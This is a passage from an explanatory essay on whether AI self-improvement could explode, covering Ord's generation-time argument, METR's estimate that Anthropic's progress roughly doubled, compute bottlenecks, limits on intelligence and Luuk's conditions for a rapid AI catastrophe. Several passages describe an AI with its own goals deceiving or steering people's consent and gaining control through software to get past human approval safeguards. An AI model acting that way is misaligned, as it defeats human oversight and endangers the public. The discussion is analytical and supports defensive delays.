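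Disagreement can also limit what AI can achieve when a plan needs people's consent. Tessler and colleagues describe how the United States changed its rules for allocating donated kidneys after people complained that the old ones were unfair to older patients and ignored medical urgency. Experts, patients and others took 20 years to work out a new formula with ten variables, which doctors and patient groups widely praised. AI could presumably have done much of the analysis and drafting in days. However, *Habermolt* (2026) points out that people taking part in AI-mediated discussions still have to read, write and come back as the debate develops. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. That would save time, but the representatives might agree more readily than the people they stand for, as the title *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation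 on a reasoning task* (2026) suggests. If so, those people may reject the result.

Consent limits an AI only while people can withhold it. A system with its own goal might deceive people, act without asking them or influence what they agree to. In the charity experiment, the facilitators shifted real money without any instruction to favour one charity over another, and Parisi and colleagues found that people trusted the process more when a facilitator was present. A more capable system that steered people deliberately might influence them much more, but agreement obtained that way wouldn't make its decisions legitimate.

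## Do these limits slow AI research itself?

The United States took 20 years to change its kidney rules, partly because so many people had a say in them. An AI company can change how it trains its next model without asking many people outside the company, and it doesn't have to wait for patients to fall ill. The self-improvement loop runs mostly on code and computing power, and computers can score many of its results. If the three proposed limits slow even AI research, they could hold back a capability explosion in every field. Otherwise, AI could keep getting better at building AI while its progress in medicine or politics stayed slow.

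### One round of the loop

When a company wants to improve on its current model, its researchers, human or artificial, think of possible changes, such as a new way of selecting training text. They write the code and try each change on small models, because trying it on a full-sized one would cost too much. Then they combine the changes that worked, train a full-sized model for weeks or months, and test it. If the new model is better at research, the company can use it as a researcher in the next round.

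Unpredictability matters when researchers have to guess which changes will still help at full scale, though this is much easier than forecasting the weather a month ahead. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) points to scaling laws, the regular patterns by which models make smaller errors in predicting text as training runs grow. These let researchers forecast some results of a costly training run before it starts. But Lambert adds that nobody knows whether smaller errors will make a model more valuable to its users. A company that guesses wrong can learn from the failure and try again.

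Missing knowledge is more of an obstacle, because nobody can look up how well an untried training method works, and trying it takes computing power and time. Questions with no right answer come up when researchers choose what to work on, and when they compare a model that writes better code with one that gives better advice.

### The time each round takes

In the growth equation, ability rises smoothly, but a new model can't help to design its successor until it exists. Ord calls the time taken by each round of this loop the generation time. In AI research, it can be months. He compares its effect to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps of that length.

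Let Tₙ be the length of the nth round and ΔAₙ the ability it adds. Ord proves that ability can rise past every level before some fixed date only if

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n = \infty$$

The condition on the left means that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, and the one on the right means that their gains add up to more than any fixed amount. Both conditions must hold. If every round takes at least a month, no more than 12 fit into a year, so the year's total gain is finite however large each round's gain is. But if the rounds shorten fast enough to meet the first condition, the same small gain in every round is enough to meet the second.

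Take a loop whose first round lasts six months and whose later rounds are each a tenth shorter than the one before. They last 6 months, 5.4 months, 4.86 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into

$$\frac{6}{1-0.9} = 60 \text{ months}$$

Suppose that no round can take less than a month, perhaps because nobody can train a model any faster. The loop reaches this floor after about 17 rounds, 50 months from the start. If each round makes the system 20% more capable, it is by then about 22 times as capable as it was at the start. After that, its capability grows 20% a month, or about ninefold a year, which is extremely fast but still ordinary exponential growth. At 60 months, when capability would have become infinite without the floor, it is about 137 times its starting level.

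A minimum generation time would therefore limit the speed of growth, and Ord thinks there very probably is one. Once the loop reaches that minimum, growth depends on how much each round adds. If each round added a fixed amount of ability, growth would become linear. If each round added a larger percentage than the last, growth would stay faster than exponential but never become vertical.

An AI can already redesign its own scaffold, the software through which it uses tools, in seconds. But Ord expects these redesigns to soon stop yielding improvements if the model inside the scaffold stays the same. Designing a better version of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, takes months. Replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips would take decades.

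The floor on generation times might also fall. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought considered AI systems that speed up the next generation's training, so that each round is shorter than the last. According to Ord, they don't suggest that this could go on forever, but it could leave the floor far below today's generation times. The lower the floor, the faster the growth that follows. Ord recommends that governments consider requiring the leading companies to report how long their rounds take.

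### Has AI research sped up?

The most direct evidence comes from inside Anthropic. The evaluator METR had staff working there for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The METR staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free for the work.

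The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but said this was very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause.

The estimate depends heavily on how METR analysed the data. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models gave 1.4. Anthropic's models may have had unusually low scores in the earlier period, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the tests than other companies do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration is much harder to see without Anthropic's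 unreleased models.

Outsiders can't check the strongest evidence. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, which left researchers at both organisations very uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding would be important, but Mowshowitz says that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

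Public data offer some support. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, but not on a fourth. The fourth had only about a year of older data for comparison, so a change could easily have gone unnoticed. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may not extend to work that computers can't check, as we would expect if verifiable rewards had produced much of the acceleration.

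METR's other major report that month tested public models directly. Kinniment and colleagues estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, then fits a curve relating length to a model's chance of success. In METR's original chart, the horizon doubled about every four months, which would multiply it by eight in a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update added tasks that take people far longer, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

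The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

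The horizon also doesn't measure everything that research requires. Ord compares it to the average time a machine runs before it breaks down. A system that never failed at one kind of task would have an infinite horizon, yet it might still learn slowly or have few original ideas. The trend shows AI rapidly taking over the well-defined parts of the loop, especially writing code. Whether the whole loop speeds up as much depends on the other parts.

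### Can research labour replace computing power?

Faster coding alone speeds up research only until something else holds it up. Kwa, who works at METR but was giving a personal opinion, considers the case where other work is a strict bottleneck. If coding took half of a researcher's time and became instant, and nothing else changed, the researcher could finish at most twice as many projects.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. Cotra works at METR but had no part in its assessment and saw only the public version.

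Models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and researchers find better methods. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress. If total progress doubles while the growth in computing power stays the same, the contribution from better methods has to triple, from half of the original total to one and a half times it. If methods had originally supplied two-thirds of the progress, their contribution would have to rise by a factor of 2.5. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about METR's estimate.

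Researchers also need computing power to test their methods. Cotra uses a simple formula in which research labour, L, and the computing power for experiments, C, matter equally to the speed of software progress, S:

$$S = L^{0.5}\,C^{0.5}$$

With C fixed, doubling S takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra suggests that AI may now have to make researchers about ten times as productive to keep up the same pace. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12. The agreement is encouraging, but people aren't very good at judging their own productivity, and Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain.

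The formula assumes that extra labour can always replace some computing power, so it can't be used to test whether a cap exists. It is the complement formula from the discussion of laboratories, with the elasticity set to 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labour could at most double the pace of progress, so labour alone couldn't have tripled the rate at which researchers improved their methods. METR's findings are therefore evidence against an elasticity that low, but only if the computing power available for experiments didn't also grow unusually fast.

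Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic's computing power for research probably grew. A company whose researchers produce many more ideas has a good reason to buy more computing power to test them. This growth doesn't conflict with METR's finding about training, because a company can add computing power for experiments without using it to train its main models. After allowing for the growth, Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

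A rough calculation shows why the share could fall so far. Tadepalli uses a version of the formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing power. If both inputs tripled, progress would triple too, and on a logarithmic scale labour would account for 55% of the gain. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%. The weakness of Tadepalli's argument is that it gives a reason for Anthropic to buy computers but doesn't show how many it bought, or whether it could get them quickly enough.

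If Tadepalli is right, AI is still partly responsible for the rest of the acceleration, because its help made the extra computers worth buying. But this feedback depends on chip factories, power stations and investors, so each cycle takes much longer than in a loop that only improves software.

A better researcher could also get more from the same computers. If AI chose experiments so well that each result took half the computing power, a company could get twice as many results from the computers it already had.

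Such savings wouldn't shorten every part of a round. Imagine a round that lasts 26 weeks, with six weeks of thinking and coding, ten of experiments and ten of training the final model. If AI made the thinking and coding instant, the round would still take 20 weeks. If it also halved the computing power the experiments needed, they could take five weeks and the whole round 15. Training the final model would then take ten of those 15 weeks, and choosing better experiments could do little more to shorten the round. For the loop to keep getting faster, researchers would also have to speed up training, as Eth and Davidson imagined.

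### Choosing what is worth doing

Efficient experiments are useful only if the research is worth doing. It is hard to test whether AI can judge this for itself, because any good published idea may already be in a model's training data.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on two research questions from papers that hadn't yet come out. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes how the agents had to design a study for each question, carry it out and interpret the results without seeing the human paper. The agents did all the engineering, but the people who wrote the original papers judged both studies and rejected them. The agents made poor use of feedback and kept going with approaches that had plainly failed.

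Two questions are a very small sample, and newer agents may do better. But METR found a similar weakness later in the year. It asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff didn't consider any of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results suggest that AI is already good at the engineering that research needs, but still poor at deciding what evidence would settle a question and at recognizing when to abandon a whole approach. The third limit, questions with no right answer, applies to AI research itself, since it is seldom possible to check quickly whether a research direction is worthwhile.

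Lambert argues that this gap will keep self-improvement slow. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test, but the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert thinks more than 90% of the difficulty in post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, is gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things. An agent that raises one score may well lower another without detecting it.

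Adding more agents may not speed up research much. Lambert expects more agents to mean more repetition, and Salvaggio says copies of one model tend to choose the same tasks. Jones's model of research accounts for this waste with an exponent, λ. If λ were 0.5, a company would need 100 times as many agents to make ten times as much progress. Developers could reduce the waste by training agents to think differently from one another or by assigning each a separate problem, so λ isn't fixed.

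People can also supply the judgement that AI lacks. Suppose they need one week of each 26-week round to choose the research direction, and everything else becomes instant. Each round would still take a week because of the human judgement involved, but research would run 26 times as fast as before. In practice, computing power would probably become the bottleneck long before people did.

It is hard to say how long AI's weakness will last. Bot Mutiny reports METR's view that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon.

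### Are good ideas running out?

Each improvement might be harder than the last, even for an AI with perfect judgement. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it. The easy fish go first, and each later one takes longer to catch. In drug research, a billion dollars, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s.

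Thorstad also uses the example of computer chips. Engineers doubled the capacity of chips about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of their research fell 18-fold. The industry kept up this pace only by putting far more people and money into research. Thorstad argues that if improving AI is similar, we should expect its progress to slow.

The chip figures may support the other side. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, so an 18-fold fall means that each doubling made the next only about 14% harder. If the researchers had been programs running on the chips, each doubling would also have doubled the number of researchers. That is far more than enough to overcome a 14% increase in difficulty, even if many of them had duplicated one another's work. In such a closed loop, ideas would have become harder to find much too slowly to prevent explosive growth.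 However, this imaginary industry would still have had to build factories, and ideas for better AI software may run out faster than ideas for better chips.

Thorstad argues more generally that we should demand strong evidence for an explosion, because it would be so unusual for very fast growth to continue while intelligence rises by orders of magnitude. Thorstad cites a famous 1960 model that extrapolated world population growth and predicted an infinite population in 2026. METR's assessment covers about a year of faster progress, so it provides little evidence about growth across orders of magnitude. It does make the start of a takeoff less speculative than it was when Thorstad wrote.

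Narayanan and Kapoor suggest in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that AI researchers could produce many more papers without having many more important ideas. The field neglected neural networks for decades because other methods were fashionable. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Johan Chu and James Evans's study of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. Thousands of AI agents that learned their sense of what matters from the same literature could make this problem worse.

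The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, accepts that this could happen. But its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that any field faces this risk and that AI research seems to be moving very fast anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to take over research gradually. The AI Futures Project replies that its forecasts involve no sudden jump, because growth can be extremely steep and still smooth.

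It also disputes that slow learning from the real world sets a fixed speed limit. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, yet teenagers learn to drive in a few months. People evidently learn much more from each hour on the road, and the group sees no reason why AI couldn't come to learn as efficiently, or more so. This is a good argument against treating today's need for data as permanent, but it doesn't show how soon AI will learn that efficiently. The comparison also leaves out the some 17 years' experience of the world that teenagers have before their first lesson.

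Ramez Naam, a futurist who is usually optimistic about technology, makes the most specific sceptical estimate. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself, but calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Suppose a loop sustains itself when each gain leads to another of the same size. If the loop were a fifth as strong as that, a 10% improvement would lead to a further 2%, then 0.4%, and so on, for a total of about 13%. If it were a tenth as strong, the total would be about 11%. AI would still improve as companies bought more computers and hired more people, but the loop wouldn't cause a capability explosion.

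Naam wrote in September 2026 that there were no signs of acceleration, but in November METR reported some, using internal data that Naam couldn't have seen. METR's report weakens Naam's case but doesn't refute it, because even a weak feedback loop can speed up progress, and the pace can double once and then stay at that level. Cotra takes the opposite view and warns that if the acceleration compounds, simply extrapolating the trend leads to superintelligence within a year.

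METR compared one period with another, so its estimate can't show whether the acceleration is compounding. Cotra's reasoning implies that AI's help has to keep growing just to hold the new pace, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. To find out who is right, researchers would need to see whether the pace rises again without a matching increase in the computing power used for experiments. Anthropic has much of the necessary data, but the public can't yet see it.

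## Could a bounded explosion still leave humans far behind?

Even if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, something will eventually stop it. People might still follow what the machines were doing if ability levelled off slightly above the best human experts, but a ceiling a thousand times higher would give people little protection.

### Where an explosion might stop

Ord lists six ceilings. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments and would fail to predict some chaotic systems and some opponents. The next ceiling is the limit of what intelligence can do with the matter and energy available. The Sun is one of about 200 billion stars in the galaxy, so a mind that needed the whole galaxy's resources would take a very long time to build. A civilisation that spreads at a steady speed for twice as long reaches only about eight times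 as many stars.

Three more limits come from today's technology. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of the best computer that physics allows. The best possible neural network may use that chip poorly compared with some design nobody has thought of. Training data leave out a lot, especially things people can't put into words, so a very intelligent system might be unable to learn certain skills. An explosion might also stall before reaching any of these limits because of a weakness in the AI that started it.

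Ord thinks an explosion might stop much lower than the highest ceiling, though people often assume it wouldn't and so imagine a machine that never makes a mistake. He also thinks two explosions might stop at different levels. But the lower ceilings may not last. A system that had reached the limits of silicon chips could design another kind of computer, and one that lacked data could run experiments. Both would take time, so these ceilings might be long delays.

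### A scale with a top

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, considered whether intelligence has a maximum even in theory. Hutter, an AI researcher, defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formal version gives an agent π the score

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} w_\mu V_\mu(\pi)$$

Here V is the agent's expected success in environment μ, from 0 to 1, and w is that environment's weight, which is larger for simpler environments. The weights sum to at most 1, so no agent can score above 1. AIXI is Hutter's name for the agent with the highest possible score. No computer could run it, but real systems could keep getting closer to it.

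Chess is similar. A perfect player would follow every line of play to the end of the game before choosing a move. That would take far more computing than anyone has, so programs can approach perfect play without reaching it. Suppose a program's score, I, rises towards a perfect 1. Hutter points out that the same progress goes to infinity if it is measured as 1/(1 − I). A score of 0.99 becomes 100, and 0.999 becomes 1,000.

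Hutter finds the original scale more natural, because 0.999 seems only slightly better than 0.99. But on long tasks, a small improvement near the maximum score can make a large difference. If I is the chance of getting each step right, a system at 0.99 completes a 100-step task without error 37% of the time, and one at 0.999 does so 90% of the time.

The existence of a limit on capability doesn't show how close humans are to it. Hutter doubted that humans are already nearly as good as possible at achieving their goals, but he couldn't rule it out.

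### How much room is there above people?

François Chollet, who designs tests of machine intelligence, thinks there is little room above human intelligence. In a March 2026 statement quoted in the economist Noah Smith's newsletter, Noahpinion, he calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". The ratio is between the skill a learner gains and the experience and other resources needed to gain it. Chollet compares raising it to "making the ball rounder", which makes little difference once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere. He accepts that the most intelligent people haven't quite reached the optimum.

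How much a perfect learner would gain depends on how far people are from that optimum. Suppose a doctor needs to see 20 cases to learn to recognise a disease. If any learner would need at least 15, a perfect learner would need only a quarter fewer cases than the doctor. If one case could be enough, a perfect learner would be 20 times as efficient. We can't tell from Chollet's analogy which is closer to the truth.

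A limit on learning efficiency also doesn't limit total skill. Sotala notes that AlphaGo trained for perhaps a year, whereas Lee Sedol had played professionally since 1995. AlphaGo needed far more games than any person could play, so it learned less from each one, but it still beat him.

Chollet expects machines to have other advantages, such as speed and perfect memory, but argues that people can get much the same benefits from computers and other tools. Smith thinks diminishing returns to intelligence are plausible, and suggests that nobody could be much better than a thoughtful person at choosing where to have lunch. But Smith doubts that tools can close the gap on other tasks, because people working together have to simplify their ideas to explain them to one another, while a computer can work directly with patterns too complicated for anyone to explain.

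Smith's example is the German company Zeiss, which makes mirrors for chip-making machines. If one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. Making mirrors this smooth requires many small techniques spread among employees, none of whom knows them all. An AI with recordings of everyone's work might combine and improve these techniques without being more intelligent than any of the employees.

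In a review of research on human expertise, Sotala argues that there is room to improve on human performance. Superforecasters predicted events 300 days away more accurately than other forecasters predicted events 100 days away, although some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on their predictions. A modest difference in method can evidently produce a large gain. However, this doesn't show that the best forecasters can be surpassed.

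Research on expertise also shows that people become skilled mainly where they get quick, clear feedback. Chess masters and weather forecasters get it, but stockbrokers and parole officers often don't, and they learn much less from experience. Some of the questions they face may be impossible to answer well. A machine might learn to answer others from millions of old records, even where a person can't learn to from a few hundred cases with vague results.

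Sotala also cites a study of exceptionally talented young people in the United States. Within roughly the top 1% of ability, about 7.5% of the highest-scoring quarter later earned patents, compared with 3.8% of the lowest quarter and 1% of the general population. In a group selected at the level of one in 10,000, 19% earned patents. The highest quarter were also about seven times as likely as the lowest to get tenure at a leading university, but universities have a limited number of such posts, so this partly reflects competition for them. The patents are better evidence that extra ability keeps producing results, at least up to the top of the human range.

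Above that range, the evidence is indirect. Sotala doubts that evolution stopped near the limit, because brains are constrained by more than their size and energy needs. Signals travel slowly along neurons, the molecular channels that produce them are unreliable, and wiring takes up a larger share of the space as a brain grows. These constraints are unrelated to how useful more intelligence would be. A human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet people can do vastly more. Part of that difference may come from language, which lets people build on what others have learned, and a similar step might not happen again.

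### A ceiling that AI located

In autumn 2026, AI found the exact ceiling for one important problem, how quickly a computer can multiply two matrices. A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers, and neural networks spend much of their time multiplying them. The standard method takes about n³ multiplications for square grids with n rows and n columns. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a better one. If each grid is cut into four blocks, the standard method multiplies eight pairs of blocks, but Strassen needed only seven. Repeating the trick inside each block reduces the exponent from 3 to

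$$\log_2 7 \approx 2.81$$

By 2024, researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. Many expected the true limit to be 2, the lowest possible value because a computer has to produce all n² numbers in the answer.

According to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026), OpenAI released an AI-generated proof on 2 October that the exponent of matrix multiplication is at most 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) then gave an explicit algorithm, whereas OpenAI had shown only that one must exist. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) extended the result to every field, meaning every number system with the usual rules for adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing.

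On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that no algorithm can do better, along with a version of the result written for the proof checker Lean. The proof works by contradiction. If a faster algorithm existed, it could be used to shrink certain networks, which check whether a list contains duplicates, below their minimum possible size.

For grids with 10,000 rows and columns, the standard method uses a trillion multiplications. Ignoring constant factors, people had reduced that to about 3 billion, and AI reduced it to 1 billion. Measured by the exponent, people had already covered 84% of the distance from 3 to the limit. This fits Chollet's picture quite well, because people had come fairly close to the optimum, and the optimum was less impressive than many had hoped.

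But this is a ceiling on one task, and people had failed to find it for more than 50 years. The episode also shows how easy it is to mistake a method's limit for the problem's limit. Mathematicians had proved that broad versions of the older approach could never get below about 2.31, but a new approach then did. Maier reports that researchers have shown the new approach can't get below 9/4. Only the November proof rules out getting below 9/4 with any other approach.

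The result doesn't set a practical limit on AI. Pass calls the new algorithm "galactic" because its hidden constants are so large that it would be useless on real computers. Engineers can still make AI cheaper by building better chips or designing networks that need fewer multiplications.

### Why a small lead can be enough

A system can beat its rivals without being close to perfect. Hutter suggests that among agents near the maximum, a tiny advantage might decide which ones survive or hold power. Suppose two companies start with ten customers each and compete for one customer at a time until one company has all 20. If the better company has a 55% chance of winning each contest, it has about an 88% chance of ending up with all the customers. If they start with 20 customers each, that chance rises to about 98%.

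Small advantages don't always accumulate like this. Losers can copy the winner or join forces against it, and laws can stop one company from taking everything. The example shows only that a ceiling on ability doesn't guarantee a limit on power.

The lead could also be large. Ord points out that self-improvement could be dangerous even if it only sped up AI research by a constant factor of ten. Each year would then bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace. If a rival was three months behind and got the same speed-up three months later, the gap would grow to two and a half years of ordinary progress. If the rival never got the speed-up, the gap after one year would be more than nine years.

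Once the leader reached a ceiling and stopped improving, a slower rival facing the same ceiling could catch up, unless the leader had already used its advantage to prevent that. People without AI could not catch up if the ceiling was above anything a human brain could reach.

Speed matters even between equally intelligent opponents. A machine that thought like a capable person but 20 times as fast could do 40 weeks of planning in a two-week crisis. Its owners could also run many copies at once. Hutter argues that if people were close to the limit of intelligence, they could record what such machines did and understand it in slow motion. But they might not understand it until after the crisis was over.

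### Luuk's conditions for a rapid catastrophe

An AI would need more than a lead over humans to cause a catastrophe. Luuk, whose model of scientific search appeared earlier, breaks the idea of a rapid catastrophe (within minutes to a couple of weeks) into six conditions.

1. A superintelligent system exists.
2. It already knows enough to cause a catastrophe.
3. If it doesn't, it can get the missing knowledge quickly.
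4. It can quickly turn that knowledge into control over something dangerous.
5. Its knowledge and control together are enough to cause a catastrophe.
6. It quickly uses them to do so.

Luuk argues that disagreements about rapid takeoff are really about which of these conditions would fail. If the AI had to invent a new physical technology, it would probably have to wait months or years for experiments, so the third condition would fail. If a dangerous system already existed, the AI might not need to invent anything, and the main question would be whether it could get past the safeguards.

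Luuk makes an exception for purely digital routes, where tests can run in moments and many can run at once. If the AI could also gain the control it needed through software alone, with no separate human approval or physical key, it might meet all the conditions before anyone reacted. Sotala similarly suggests that an AI could start with the fields it could master fastest, such as mathematics and software security, and might gain enough power from them without doing new physics.

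The requirements in Luuk's chain aren't independent, because a more capable system would be better at getting both knowledge and control, so their probabilities can't simply be multiplied. There are five requirements, since an AI needs to meet only one of the second and third conditions. If each had an 80% chance and they were independent, all five would be met about a third of the time. Luuk also says that the conditions are sufficient for a rapid catastrophe but not necessary, and that a catastrophe could happen by accident or more slowly.

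### Would slow steps leave time to respond?

If an AI had to build equipment or wait for experiments, people would have more chances to notice and stop it. Luuk calls this "an explosion in slow motion" and recommends adding delays where technology doesn't already impose them. For example, a critical action might need approval from two people or a physical key, so that persuading one employee would not be enough.

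Luuk tested the effect of such delays in simulations. In the digital version, the highly intelligent researcher was 8.6 times as fast as the ordinary one. Adding compulsory authorisation at ten points cut this to 2.8 times, because waiting slowed the more intelligent researcher proportionally more, as it had wasted little time to begin with. This supports using such checks, but the simulated researchers couldn't bypass them. Luuk accepts that if every complex system had a flaw that a superintelligence could exploit, restricting what the AI controls would eventually fail, and people would have to rely on its goals being safe. But the AI would still have to find the flaw and exploit it before defenders responded. The defenders might have capable AI of their own, a possibility that Sotala raises but doesn't explore.

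Time also helps only if people use it. Ord worries that self-improvement would speed up AI's abilities more than safety research or public debate. Larger jumps between models would also give society fewer chances to learn from harm done by moderately powerful ones. With a tenfold speed-up, AI would make 20 years' worth of ordinary progress in the two years it might take to pass a law. Slow laboratory work might keep much of that progress from reaching medicine or manufacturing by then, but it would not slow an attack carried out entirely through software.

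Companies may also remove some current delays. Luuk expects commercial pressure to lead them to give AI systems more freedom to act and to weaken approval steps that slow the systems down. Safeguards would then be weakest in digital systems, where an AI could act fastest.
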